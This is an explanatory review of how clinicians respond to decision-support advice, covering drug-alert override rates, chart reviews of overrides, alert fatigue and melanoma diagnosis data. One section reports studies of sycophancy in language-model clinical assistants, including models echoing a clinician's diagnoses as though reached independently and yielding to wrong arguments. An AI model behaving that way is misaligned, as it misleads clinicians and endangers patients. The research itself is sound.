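# How clinicians respond to decision support that disagrees with them, and the pressure this puts on clinical assistants to agree

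## What it means for decision support to disagree with a clinician

Clinical decision support is software that advises a doctor, nurse or pharmacist about a particular patient. It ranges from a one-line warning about a dose to a program that discusses a diagnosis in ordinary language. Sometimes the advice conflicts with what the clinician thinks or is about to do. Changing course and keeping to the original judgment can each be right, because clinicians and software both make mistakes.

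Patients are worse off when a clinician dismisses good advice or follows bad advice. The clinician's reaction may also shape the software. Developers train the newest assistants partly on what users like, and buyers choose among competing products. If clinicians prefer agreement, training and purchasing could both favour assistants that agree with clinicians even when they are wrong.

### Forms of decision support

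The simplest form of disagreement is the drug alert. When a doctor enters a prescription, the software checks it against rules about dose, age, allergy, kidney function and other drugs, and displays a warning if a rule applies. An interruptive alert, or pop-up, stops the doctor from continuing until they click a button or give a reason for going ahead. A passive alert is a line of text next to the order that needs no response. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) studied a passive system in the emergency department of a Seoul hospital. An order there for two grams of the antibiotic ceftriaxone could set off a warning about the patient's kidneys.

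An override means going ahead with the original order after an alert. Park and colleagues also counted a repeat order within 48 hours as an override, because many doctors dropped an order after the alert and then entered the same one again. A study that relied on the computer's log alone would count those doctors as having taken the advice.

A diagnostic second opinion gives its own answer to the question the doctor is trying to answer. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that classifies an image of a skin lesion as either melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or an ordinary mole, and gives its reasons in terms a dermatologist would recognise.

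Other systems start from the clinician's draft and criticise it. *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 preprint by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, cites two forerunners from 1983, including ATTENDING, a program that critiqued a physician's management plan. Their system, which they tested on 70 American physicians, is a customised version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The published account, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), describes a table that lists each candidate diagnosis, whether it came from the clinician, the software or both, and the findings for and against it.

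GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict which words come next and can therefore answer questions put in ordinary language. Unlike a pop-up or an image classifier, a conversational assistant built on such a model can change its answer when a clinician argues with it. One physician in the trial objected that the assistant had described a fever that was not in the case description. The recorded temperature was 99.6 °F, below the usual threshold of 100.4 °F, and the assistant correctly conceded the point in its next message.

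### Before, during and after the decision

People use "disagreement" for several situations that require different measurements. In the clearest case, a clinician has already formed a judgment and the advice contradicts it. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, 43 of the physicians wrote down their answers before they consulted the assistant. With answers from before and after the advice, a researcher can calculate a switch rate, the share of disagreements in which the clinician changes to the system's answer.

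A drug alert often does not contradict anything the doctor has concluded. The doctor may have already considered the patient's kidney function and chosen the dose anyway, and a standard warning does not address that reasoning. Park and colleagues blamed the excess of unnecessary alerts on rules that ignore the individual patient's condition. An override may therefore mean that the doctor weighed the warning and rejected it, already knew the information, or never read the text. A passive system does not collect reasons for overrides, so its log cannot be used to distinguish these cases.

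Sometimes the clinician sees the advice before deciding anything, as the other 27 physicians in the trial did. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning* points out that the clinician's own opinion may then never fully form. A disagreement may therefore never become visible. If the final answer matches the advice, the advice may have persuaded the clinician, or the clinician might have reached the same answer without it.

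According to the same guidance, which is based on interviews and published research, clinicians are more likely to accept advice uncritically when it comes early and to reject it without justification when it comes late. Everett and colleagues found no clear difference in overall diagnostic score between the two orders. Physicians scored 85% when the assistant went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% when they used only conventional resources. The trial was designed to detect a ten-point difference, so it could have missed a smaller effect of timing.

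### Eight possible outcomes

Whether a clinician reacted well depends on who was right. Jussupow and colleagues (2021), in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions*, examined how physicians assess advice from a diagnostic system, and sorted the encounters into four categories by whether the physician and the system were each right or wrong. Rosenbacke (2025), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, relabelled the categories to highlight three errors: ignoring correct advice, giving in to wrong advice, and being reassured by wrong advice that matches one's own mistake. Rosenbacke, Melhus and Stuckler (2024), in *False conflict and false confirmation errors are crucial components of AI accuracy*, looked for these errors in the melanoma data of Chanda and colleagues.

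In their reply to the Rosenbacke article, Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024) accepted the three errors but objected that counting only errors gives a lopsided picture. They divided each box by whether the doctor changed or kept their initial judgment, for a total of eight outcomes. The numbers below are their counts for 109 physicians, who judged each lesion first without help and later with the program's advice and explanations.

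| Clinician at first | Advice | Clinician switches | Clinician stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Mistake corrected (199) | Correct advice ignored: "true conflict error" (160) |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong advice followed: "false conflict error" (64) | Wrong advice rejected (82) |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right answer, against the advice (19) | "False confirmation error" (131) |
| Right | Right | Wrong answer, against the advice (58) | Right throughout (795) |

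Suppose a patient has a melanoma on the shoulder, which the doctor takes for a mole and the program correctly labels a melanoma. If the doctor accepts the program's label, the patient gets a biopsy. If the doctor keeps the original diagnosis, that is a true conflict error, and the patient goes home with untreated cancer. Now suppose the doctor suspects melanoma but the program labels the melanoma a mole. If the doctor defers to the program, that is a false conflict error, and the cancer again goes untreated.

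In a false confirmation, the doctor and the program both mistake the spot for a mole. Nothing prompts a second look, and the doctor may become more certain. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, observed this rise in confidence among 28 pathology experts when a program's output matched their earlier estimates.

In 58 cases, physicians diagnosing melanoma switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one even though the program's advice was also correct. Wies and colleagues suggest that unrealistic explanations may have caused this. Another possibility is that the physicians' answers varied between rounds, which were at least two weeks apart, because people who look at the same picture twice do not always give the same answer. This may also explain some of the other switches in the table.

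The errors all have the same outcome for the patient with the melanoma, but they need different remedies. More persuasive advice should reduce true conflict errors, in which the doctor rejects correct advice, but it will also produce more false conflict errors, in which the doctor abandons a correct judgment for wrong advice. It won't reduce false confirmation, because the doctor already agrees with the wrong advice.

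The frequency of false confirmation depends heavily on how often the software is wrong. In Rosenbacke's experiment, the system was deliberately set up to be wrong 40% of the time. Eleven physicians made 330 judgments about children's risk of recurrent ear infections, and false confirmation accounted for two-thirds of all errors. In the melanoma data, the program was right in 80% of cases, and false confirmation accounted for 131 of the 413 final errors, a little under a third. In false confirmation, the doctor is already wrong before seeing any advice, so the program doesn't cause the original mistake, but the patient loses a chance of correction. In the web survey *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy*, dermatologists kept their wrong answer 99% of the time when the program was also wrong, compared with 54% when the program was right.

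Researchers disagree about when a physician who uses decision support needs a second human opinion. The ethicists Kempt and Nagel proposed that no further step is necessary when the software agrees with the first physician, and that a second human should weigh in when it differs substantially. Jongsma and Sand replied that agreement needs checking as much as disagreement does. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues argue in *AI and XAI second opinion* (2025) that the answer depends on how common and how harmful false confirmation is, and they expect it to be pervasive.

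The table simplifies medicine. Rosenbacke concedes that dividing diagnoses into right and wrong leaves no room for "maybe", and that the true diagnosis often remains uncertain, especially in patients with several diseases. The table also counts a missed melanoma and an unnecessary biopsy as one error each, though patients would not consider them equal.

### Why an acceptance rate is not enough

Counting how often clinicians act on advice is much easier than finding out whether they should have. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* (2026), for example, scores an alert as successful if the clinician then took a substantive action, such as placing an order or documenting a diagnosis, whether or not that action was right for the patient.

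The melanoma counts show that the same switch rate can go with very different accuracy. The physicians and the program disagreed in 505 cases, and the physicians switched in 263 of them, or 52%. They ended up with the right answer in 281 of the 505. With the same number of switches, they could have been right in as many as 409 cases or as few as 117, depending on which cases they switched in.

How much a doctor should defer to the program depends on how the doctor's accuracy compares with the program's on the cases where they differ. Across all 109 physicians, deferring more often would have been better, since the program was right in 359 of the 505 disagreements. But among the 15 best performers it was right in only 13 of 39, so these doctors would have done better to ignore it whenever it contradicted them. Wies and colleagues report that this group made 26 errors without the program and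 38 with it. Some of that decline is probably an artefact, because people selected for a good score tend to do less well on the next round, but the conclusion drawn from the disagreements still holds.

Clinicians who override a very high proportion of drug alerts may be practicing well if most of the alerts do not fit the patient, which is what the reviewers in Seoul concluded.

### Language models, ratings and sycophancy

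In the melanoma study, the program produced its answer without access to the doctor's, yet both were wrong in 150 cases, compared with about 100 expected if their errors were unrelated. This is presumably because some lesions are hard for everyone to diagnose. A conversational assistant can also repeat a clinician's error because clinicians often tell it the diagnosis they suspect before asking for its opinion.

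The way developers train language models gives some reason to expect the models to agree with users too readily. After a model has learned from text, people rate its answers, and the developers adjust it to produce more of the kind that people rate highly. They usually do this with a reward model, a second model that learns to predict the ratings. Everett and colleagues explain that if raters tend to favour agreement and flattery, the training will reward those along with accuracy. The usual name for the result is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right.

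The assistant that withdrew the non-existent fever was right to agree with its user. A test for sycophancy therefore has to include users who are right as well as users who are wrong. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 published hospital cases and 21 configurations of eight language models. They asked each model for a list of possible diagnoses, then gave it a clinician's reasoning, told it to analyze the case independently, and asked again.

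Giving models an expert's reasoning that included the correct diagnosis raised the share of their diagnosis lists containing it by an average of 20.4 percentage points, though some of this gain was just copying. Reasoning that omitted the correct diagnosis lowered the share by 5.4 points on average, and by almost 30 points for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Lopez and colleagues call this effect "content steering," in which the model repeats the clinician's own material as though it had reached it independently. They distinguish it from open agreement because a clinician will find it harder to notice.

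Everett and colleagues had found the same thing in their trial. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the clinician's diagnoses appeared in the assistant's supposedly independent list 48% of the time when the assistant had seen them first, and 3% when it had not. They made this comparison after the fact and on few cases, but the gap is very large. A physician who treats such a list as a second opinion may mistake repetition of their own diagnoses for independent agreement.

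Lopez and colleagues also had simulated clinicians argue with the models. When GPT-4o had the wrong diagnosis and the clinician argued for the right one, it switched every time. When it had the right diagnosis and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one, it switched 97% of the time. The versions of GPT-5 that reason at length before answering accepted a correct argument in 26 to 28% of cases and a wrong one in about 6 to 7%. A model that rarely gives in to wrong clinicians can therefore also hold on to most of its own mistakes. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o and these versions of GPT-5, so the figures are a better guide to the range of possible behaviour than to current products.

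## How often alerts are overridden, and how often that is right

Researchers have counted how prescribers respond to drug alerts since at least 2000. In most of these studies, prescribers went ahead with more than half of the orders that set off an alert. It is much less certain how often they were right to do so.

### What the override rate counts

The override rate is the share of displayed alerts after which the prescriber kept the original order. A doctor who sees 20 alerts and changes three orders has overridden 17 alerts, a rate of 85%. Researchers have to decide which alerts to include and what counts as keeping an order, and these decisions can change the rate by tens of percentage points.

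In *Overrides of Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Primary Care Clinics*, Slight, Nanji and colleagues found that prescribers overrode 82,899 of 157,483 alerts, or 53%, over three years at practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The software sorted drug interaction alerts into three levels. Level 1 alerts required the prescriber to stop one of the drugs before continuing, level 2 alerts let the prescriber continue after choosing a reason from a list, and level 3 alerts were passive. The researchers counted only alerts that required a reason, so their figures leave out warnings that prescribers could not override and those they could ignore without a click.

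That average depends heavily on one kind of alert. Almost half of the warnings concerned duplicate drugs, and prescribers overrode only 30% of these, compared with 74% of all other alerts. If the practices had switched off their duplicate warnings, their override rate would have risen sharply without any prescriber behaving differently.

Computer logs can also miss overrides. Park and colleagues reported an override rate of 61.9% for their emergency department in Seoul, using the log alone. When they later read patients' records and counted repeat orders as well, the rate was 92.9%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the second study covered only 20 frequently overridden alerts and the hospital had changed its drug database in the meantime. But within the second study, at least 155 of the 182 alerts logged as accepted had in fact been overridden.

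"Accepted" can cover very different decisions. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, Massmann, Petry and colleagues (2025) studied pop-ups at Sanford Health, an American health system, that warned doctors when a patient's genes slowed the breakdown of certain anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can then build up in the blood. The researchers counted an alert as accepted if the doctor lowered the dose, dropped the drug or ordered a different painkiller. The new painkiller could be an opioid, which may carry more risk than the original drug.

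### Pooled estimates

The preprint *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts and found a pooled override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0 to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. An earlier meta-analysis of 16 articles, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), found a rate of 90% (interval 85 to 95%).

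At an override rate of 90%, prescribers act on one alert in ten, and at 80% they act on twice as many. The lower rate in the newer analysis doesn't show that prescribers had become more receptive, because the two teams pooled different sets of studies. The 2024 analysis also reports an I² of 100%, which means that practically all of the estimated variation between its studies goes beyond what chance would produce. Its 90% is an average over hospitals with different software, patients and counting rules, so it is a poor prediction for any particular hospital.

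Pooling studies helps even less in determining whether the clinician or the alert was right. Across the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues gathered, reviewers judged anywhere from 3.2% to over 90% of overrides inappropriate. Only five of the 44 studies examined clinical outcomes.

A system may still be useful even if clinicians override most of its alerts. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review of research on computerized decision support, found high override rates, but also found that ordering systems with drug-related decision support were associated with fewer medication errors. Prescribers may prevent a good deal of harm by acting on a small share of the alerts.

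### Severity, specialty and the patient's history

How often prescribers heed an alert depends strongly on what the software requires of them. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 123,914 prescriptions that the software at a Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital flagged in 2024. The study counted a flagged prescription as intercepted if it did not go out.

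| Level | What the doctor had to do | Flagged prescriptions | Intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 0.99% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.9% |

Some prescriptions went out after the doctor had revised them, so the interception rate is not simply 100% minus the override rate. The figures also don't measure how persuasive the advice was. At the mandatory level, the doctor could not issue the prescription without revising it, so we would expect a rate near 100% even if every doctor thought the software was wrong. The warning level is better evidence of doctors' judgment, since they could refuse the advice by writing a sentence. The levels probably also covered different kinds of problem. If so, the table mixes the effect of the required response with the effect of how serious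 the problem was.

The kind of problem made a difference. Doctors withheld 68% of the prescriptions that the software flagged for dose or frequency, but fewer than 2% of those it flagged because the drug did not suit the recorded diagnosis. A wrong dose may be a slip that a doctor is glad to correct, whereas an alert about the drug itself challenges the choice of treatment, or may arise only because the recorded diagnosis is incomplete.

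A change to one rule can shift the figures for a whole hospital. In April 2024, pharmacists at a Shanghai hospital rewrote the dosage rule for a nasal spray in children aged 3 to 11. Flagged doses of the spray rose from between two and four a month to 3,022 in May. Over the year, doctors withheld 85% of the prescriptions flagged for the spray's dose. The hospital's overall interception rate rose from 22% in March to 40% in May, and much of that rise presumably came from the spray.

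In the study of gene-guided painkiller alerts, overrides ranged from 4% in emergency care (3 of 75 alerts) to 57% in rheumatology (64 of 112). The patient's history made an even larger difference. Doctors overrode 4% of alerts for patients with no earlier prescription for this kind of painkiller and 60% for patients with one. After adjustment for department and other factors, the odds of an override were about 39 times as high for patients with an earlier prescription. Many rheumatology patients have presumably taken these drugs for years, while emergency doctors are more often starting one, so the gap between departments may partly reflect differences in patients rather than in doctors' stubbornness or expertise. Even after the adjustment, primary care doctors had higher odds of overriding than doctors in other departments.

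For *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, Biady, Lee and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 Australian doctors and pharmacists and showed them the interaction alerts that came up most often at a teaching hospital. Participants felt more comfortable overriding an alert if the patient had already taken the combination without trouble, which may explain why an earlier prescription matters so much. One general practitioner would continue a combination that another doctor had started, but would not start it after seeing the alert. A hospital doctor reported clicking past warnings about anti-nausea drugs almost daily because the drugs were part of the standard treatment after surgery.

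The four general practitioners in these interviews were the group most likely to say they would follow an alert, but primary care doctors at Sanford overrode 52% of the painkiller alerts. The interviews were few and used screenshots, so they are better evidence of why clinicians follow or override alerts than of how often they do.

The clinician's seniority and how ill the patient is seem to matter less than the patient's history with the drug. In a Korean emergency department, *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* found that residents overrode 64% of alerts and faculty overrode 56%. The rate was 57% for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill.

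*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined 101,492 allergy alerts from one year at a hospital in Alabama, where prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. Many of these overrides were probably sound, because in 70% of cases the patient had received the ordered drug before, and in 90% the patient's allergy list named a related drug rather than the one ordered.

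But prescribers overrode 98.8% of the alerts even when the record showed no earlier dose, and 98.5% when the listed reaction was potentially life-threatening. These rates would probably be lower if prescribers had been weighing each warning. Masud and colleagues raise the possibility that overriding has become automatic, a habit that researchers often link to alert fatigue.

### How reviewers judge an override

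To find out whether overrides were right, researchers usually draw a sample and have pharmacists or physicians read the patients' charts. The reviewers first agree on criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines and published evidence, then check whether the reason for each override was acceptable and whether the chart supports it. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a systematic review of 23 studies, found that the share of overrides judged appropriate by such criteria ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

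Much of this spread comes from the type of alert. Nanji led a second analysis of the alerts from the Harvard-affiliated practices, in which reviewers judged 53% of 600 overrides appropriate on average. Prescribers had overridden allergy, age and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, between 77% and 79%, but the reviewers approved 92% of the allergy overrides, 39% of the age overrides and only 12% of the kidney overrides.

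Most allergy overrides among hospital patients were also appropriate. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2017) examined overrides at a 793-bed teaching hospital. According to the 2020 systematic review, the study found that 96.5% of allergy overrides and 98% of duplicate-drug overrides were appropriate, compared with 62% of drug-interaction overrides.

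Some reviewers judge whether an override was appropriate largely by the drugs involved. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, examined 496 overrides of interaction alerts at the same Harvard-affiliated practices. They classed overrides as inappropriate when the drug combination raised the risk of specific serious harms, and generally accepted overrides for drugs applied to the skin, eyes or ears. By these rules, 68.2% of the overrides were appropriate. Of the 158 inappropriate ones, 45 put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure and 34 at risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous excess of the chemical messenger serotonin. The sample came from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so the result may not hold for their colleagues.

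Other reviewers ask whether the warning matters for the particular patient, which can reverse the conclusion. Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, assessed 647 alerts at a German university hospital for both correctness and relevance to the patient. One alert warned that the blood-pressure drugs candesartan and spironolactone can together raise potassium to a dangerous level. The warning is correct, but the pharmacists classed the alert as irrelevant if the patient's potassium was normal.

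Of the 647 alerts, 535 were judged correct in content, but only 105 of these were judged relevant to the patient. If an override is appropriate only when the alert's content is wrong, a doctor who overrode all 647 would have been right 17% of the time. If overriding a correct but irrelevant alert is also appropriate, the doctor would have been right 84% of the time.

The second test seems closer to what a good doctor does, but a normal potassium level today does not rule out a high one next week. The warning may be meant to make sure somebody checks.

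Researchers measure agreement between reviewers with kappa, which is 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The 2020 review reports values from 0.79 to 0.97, which indicates excellent agreement. Park and colleagues obtained only 0.47 when judging whether an alert was relevant and 0.28 when judging whether the doctor had responded well. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all cases fall into one category, as they did in Seoul. Two reviewers who each approve 92% of responses will agree on 85% of them by chance alone, so they can agree on 89% and still have a kappa of 0.28.

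High agreement within a team does not guarantee that another team would reach the same verdict. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) also covers kidney alerts, and Nanji was a co-author. The 2020 review gives the same three-year period and almost the same override rate for this study as for Nanji's analysis of 600 overrides. However, it lists 29.4% of the overrides in this study as appropriate, compared with 12% in Nanji's. Reviewers within each team agreed closely, with kappas of about 0.9, but the choice of criteria or sample can more than double the share of overrides judged appropriate.

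In Shanghai, pharmacists reviewed some of the prescriptions that doctors wanted to keep despite a warning from the software. If the doctor gave a reason and a pharmacist was online, the pharmacist had 30 seconds to respond before the prescription went out. Pharmacists approved 868 of these prescriptions and disapproved 220, and doctors accepted 160 of the disapprovals. Pharmacists therefore agreed with the doctor in most of the cases they reviewed. But 30 seconds allows only a quick check, and they reviewed barely 1% of all flagged prescriptions.

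### The same override rate, with opposite results

Even reliably judging whether each override was right would leave something out. For example, three clinicians could each see 1,000 alerts, 50 of which matter for the patient, and each override 900. The first reads every alert and acts on all 50 that matter, plus 50 that do not. The second overrides all 50 that matter and acts on 100 that do not. The third overrides 90% of alerts without reading them, regardless of content.

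| | Reads carefully | Misses every important alert | Clicks without reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Important alerts acted on | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Overrides that were appropriate | 900 of 900 (100%) | 850 of 900 (94%) | 855 of 900 (95%) |

A reviewer could not distinguish these clinicians by their override rates, and could barely do so by the share of their overrides that were appropriate. When few alerts matter, almost any override will be appropriate, even a careless one. In a random sample of 100 overrides from each clinician, the reviewer would expect to find no mistakes by the first and about five by each of the others. Those few mistakes would be the only sign that the second and third clinicians were missing most or all of the important warnings.

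The pattern was similar in Seoul, where 340 of the 355 overrides, or 96%, were justified. But only 28 of the 382 alerts were clinically relevant, and the doctors wrongly overrode 15 of those. The count of 28 is uncertain, partly because the reviewers disagreed so much and partly because they counted an alert as relevant only if it had helped the doctor. Still, a department could report that 96% of its overrides were justified even though its doctors wrongly overrode about half of the relevant alerts.

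To detect this, researchers have to review accepted alerts as well as overridden ones and work out what share of the important alerts led to a change. Park and colleagues sampled both, but Slight and colleagues sampled only overrides in their study of interaction alerts, so their 68.2% does not measure the share of important alerts that prescribers acted on.

### Whether an override is a disagreement

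At the Harvard-affiliated practices, prescribers who overrode an alert had to choose a reason. For drug interactions, the most common was "will monitor as recommended", at 48%, followed by "will adjust dose as recommended", at 18%. In about two-thirds of these overrides, the prescriber claimed to be following the advice that came with the warning. The computer recorded an override because both drugs stayed on the patient's list, but by their own account these prescribers agreed about the risk. For allergy alerts, the usual reason was that the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction, which does dispute the warning.

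Prescribers often did not do what they had promised. Slight and colleagues checked the charts for 121 appropriate overrides of interaction alerts in which the prescriber had promised to monitor the patient. They looked for evidence such as a clotting test within three weeks for a patient on the blood thinner warfarin, and found the monitoring in only 43 cases (36%). Of the original 496 overrides, 338 (68.2%) had passed the first screening as appropriate, but prescribers carried out the intended action in only 214, or 43% of the 496.

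Some of the reasons doctors give for overriding alerts may mean nothing. Doctors in Alabama told Masud and colleagues that they often see an irrelevant alert coming and pick whatever option is quickest, such as the default. The most frequent reason there was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", which accounted for 43% of overrides even though the alerts were for allergies. In *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, Wright, McEvoy and colleagues looked at the reasons that health record systems offer or record. Many were that the alert was inaccurate, and some left the matter to another person, who often could not see the message.

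Even when a prescriber records a reason for overriding an alert, it is often unclear whether they disagreed with the alert. Acceptance is just as hard to interpret. In Shanghai, a doctor who revised a prescription at the mandatory level may still have thought the first version was better. At Sanford, the pop-up removed the painkiller by default, so a doctor could have accepted the warning because they agreed with it or because they were in a hurry.

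## What alert fatigue is and whether it explains overrides

When clinicians override nearly every alert, the usual explanation is alert fatigue, meaning that they have seen so many useless warnings that they no longer attend to the useful ones. This is plausible, but few researchers have tested it, partly because few have said how to recognise alert fatigue.

### Definition and measurement

Ray, Wilson and colleagues, in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (2026), searched 22 systematic reviews for a working definition of alert fatigue, meaning criteria for deciding whether it is present. They found one, in a review that used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. Most of the others counted alerts, overrides or acceptances. Only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

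Ray and colleagues recommend defining alert fatigue as a statistically significant, sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other influences on how clinicians respond. This definition would exclude a bad week on an understaffed ward, because the fall has to last, and a doctor who has ignored alerts since the first day, because that doctor's rate of appropriate responses has not fallen. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal is hypothetical, and it still needs testing.

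Under the recommended definition, the override rate can rise without any alert fatigue. In an invented example, a doctor sees 100 alerts a month, acts on the 40 that matter and overrides the other 60. The hospital then adds rules that produce 100 more alerts a month, all irrelevant. The doctor overrides these too and still acts on the 40 that matter. The override rate has risen from 60% to 80% (160 of 200), but every response is still appropriate, so there is no fatigue. A hospital that tracked only overrides would probably conclude that its doctors had stopped paying attention.

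The recommended measure can also mislead unless researchers calculate it separately for the important alerts. Suppose the doctor acted on 30 of the 40 important alerts before the change and only 25 of the 40 after it. The share of appropriate responses still rises, from 90 of 100 (90%) to 185 of 200 (92.5%), because the added alerts are easy to get right.

### Habituation, overload and distrust

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a stream of poor alerts might make clinicians less responsive, and each predicts something different.

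Habituation, or desensitization, means that people respond less to a warning the more often they have seen it. If habituation is the main cause of overrides, clinicians should accept a new alert often at first and then less over time, even if the alert remains just as useful. Hospitals could then regain clinicians' attention by retiring old alerts or changing their appearance.

Overload means clinicians lack the time or attention to sort relevant warnings from irrelevant ones. If overload explains overrides, clinicians would accept fewer alerts when patients are complicated, when the clinic is busy and when several alerts arrive together. They would miss important warnings along with trivial ones, and would accept new alerts no more often than old ones.

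It can be reasonable to distrust alerts that are usually irrelevant. Psychologists have found that people tend to act on a signal about as often as doing so has proved useful, which they call probability matching. A doctor who has found one alert in ten useful would act on roughly one in ten. If distrust is the main cause of overrides, doctors' responses should depend on how useful each kind of alert has been, and doctors should act on more alerts when the alerts improve.

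Few alerts in the Seoul emergency department were clinically relevant, so doctors there had good reason to expect the next one to be useless. That does not justify leaving it unread, because the effort of reading a line of text is small compared with the harm that missing a dangerous dose could do.

Ray and colleagues suggest comparing override rates across types of alert as a rough check. Fatigue is a more likely explanation if the rates are similar than if they differ. At the Harvard-affiliated practices described earlier, prescribers overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, although reviewers approved most of the allergy overrides and few of the kidney ones. That pattern looks like inattention. But the same prescribers overrode a much smaller share of duplicate-drug alerts, so they cannot have been dismissing every alert unread.

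### Tests of the explanations

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two possible explanations for alert fatigue, habituation and overload, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The records covered three and a half years and included about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

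Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians who saw more patients or had more visits were no less likely to accept alerts. However, the likelihood that a clinician would accept a reminder dropped by 30% with each additional reminder per visit. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats, meaning the same clinician had already received them for the same patient that year. For every five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats, acceptance of reminders fell by 10%.

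Clinicians in the study showed little sign of habituation. Of six newly introduced reminders, only one had an early peak in acceptance followed by a drop. That reminder was for flu vaccination in patients over 65, and acceptance probably fell because more patients had been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on.

Once clinicians had overridden a drug alert for a patient, they overrode 99.9% of the repeats. They may have been overloaded, or they may have been sensible, since a doctor who has considered a combination of drugs and chosen it has little reason to think again at every renewal. Ancker and colleagues could not review more than a million alerts by hand, so they used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts and could not say which overrides were appropriate. Their data therefore cannot show fatigue in the sense that Ray and colleagues recommend.

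Overload also explains some of the results poorly. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders. Nurse practitioners and physicians both accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, but nurse practitioners were about four times as likely to accept one, even after adjustment for how ill their patients were. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may rely on the software more because they have had less training in pharmacology. The study also does not rule out habituation to alerts in general. These clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have grown used to reminders long before the six new ones appeared.

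Ancker and colleagues summarise earlier research with mixed results. In one study, doctors' response to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, as habituation would predict. In another, on interactions with the blood thinner warfarin, the only factor linked to inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that appeared at the same time. That study was small, but it is better evidence of overload than most because it counted inappropriate overrides rather than all overrides. However, an influential review found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the percentage overridden. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance*, a review of 60 articles, lists alert frequency as one of only two factors with contradictory effects, since some studies linked it to higher acceptance and others to lower.

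Before-and-after studies can give a false impression of success, because removing alerts that clinicians always override lowers the override rate even if they respond to the remaining alerts as before. At one hospital, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital discontinued irrelevant alerts. The pharmacists may have begun to pay more attention, but the removal alone could also explain the drop. If they had been accepting 7 of every 100 alerts, and the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode, they would now be accepting 7 of every 50, which is an override rate of 86%.

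### What clinicians say

Litchfield (2025), in *Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care*, reviewed nine studies of general practitioners' views, five of them from the United Kingdom. The doctors complained that their screens were so crowded with prompts that they could not see them all. One described leaving an anticoagulation reminder unanswered because it was one of six or seven and would have added five or ten minutes to the consultation. Others were wary of the advice itself because they had seen no evidence for it or knew of interactions the software had missed.

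The same doctors also valued the reminders. In five of the studies, they thought alerts could make care safer by making them reconsider a decision, even if only briefly before dismissing the alert. One doctor liked prompts for diabetes care because it involves 17 tasks and two or three are easy to miss. Another had learned some prescribing rules from seeing the same warnings repeatedly. In each case, the doctor may dismiss the alert and still benefit from it.

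In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites. The doctors sometimes failed to notice an alert, sometimes recognised it by its colour or title and dismissed it unread, and sometimes worked hard to understand what it required. Only that effort to understand alerts consistently felt tiring. Many considered quick dismissal efficient and were confident that they knew which alert they were closing, though alerts for allergies and drug interactions often look the same.

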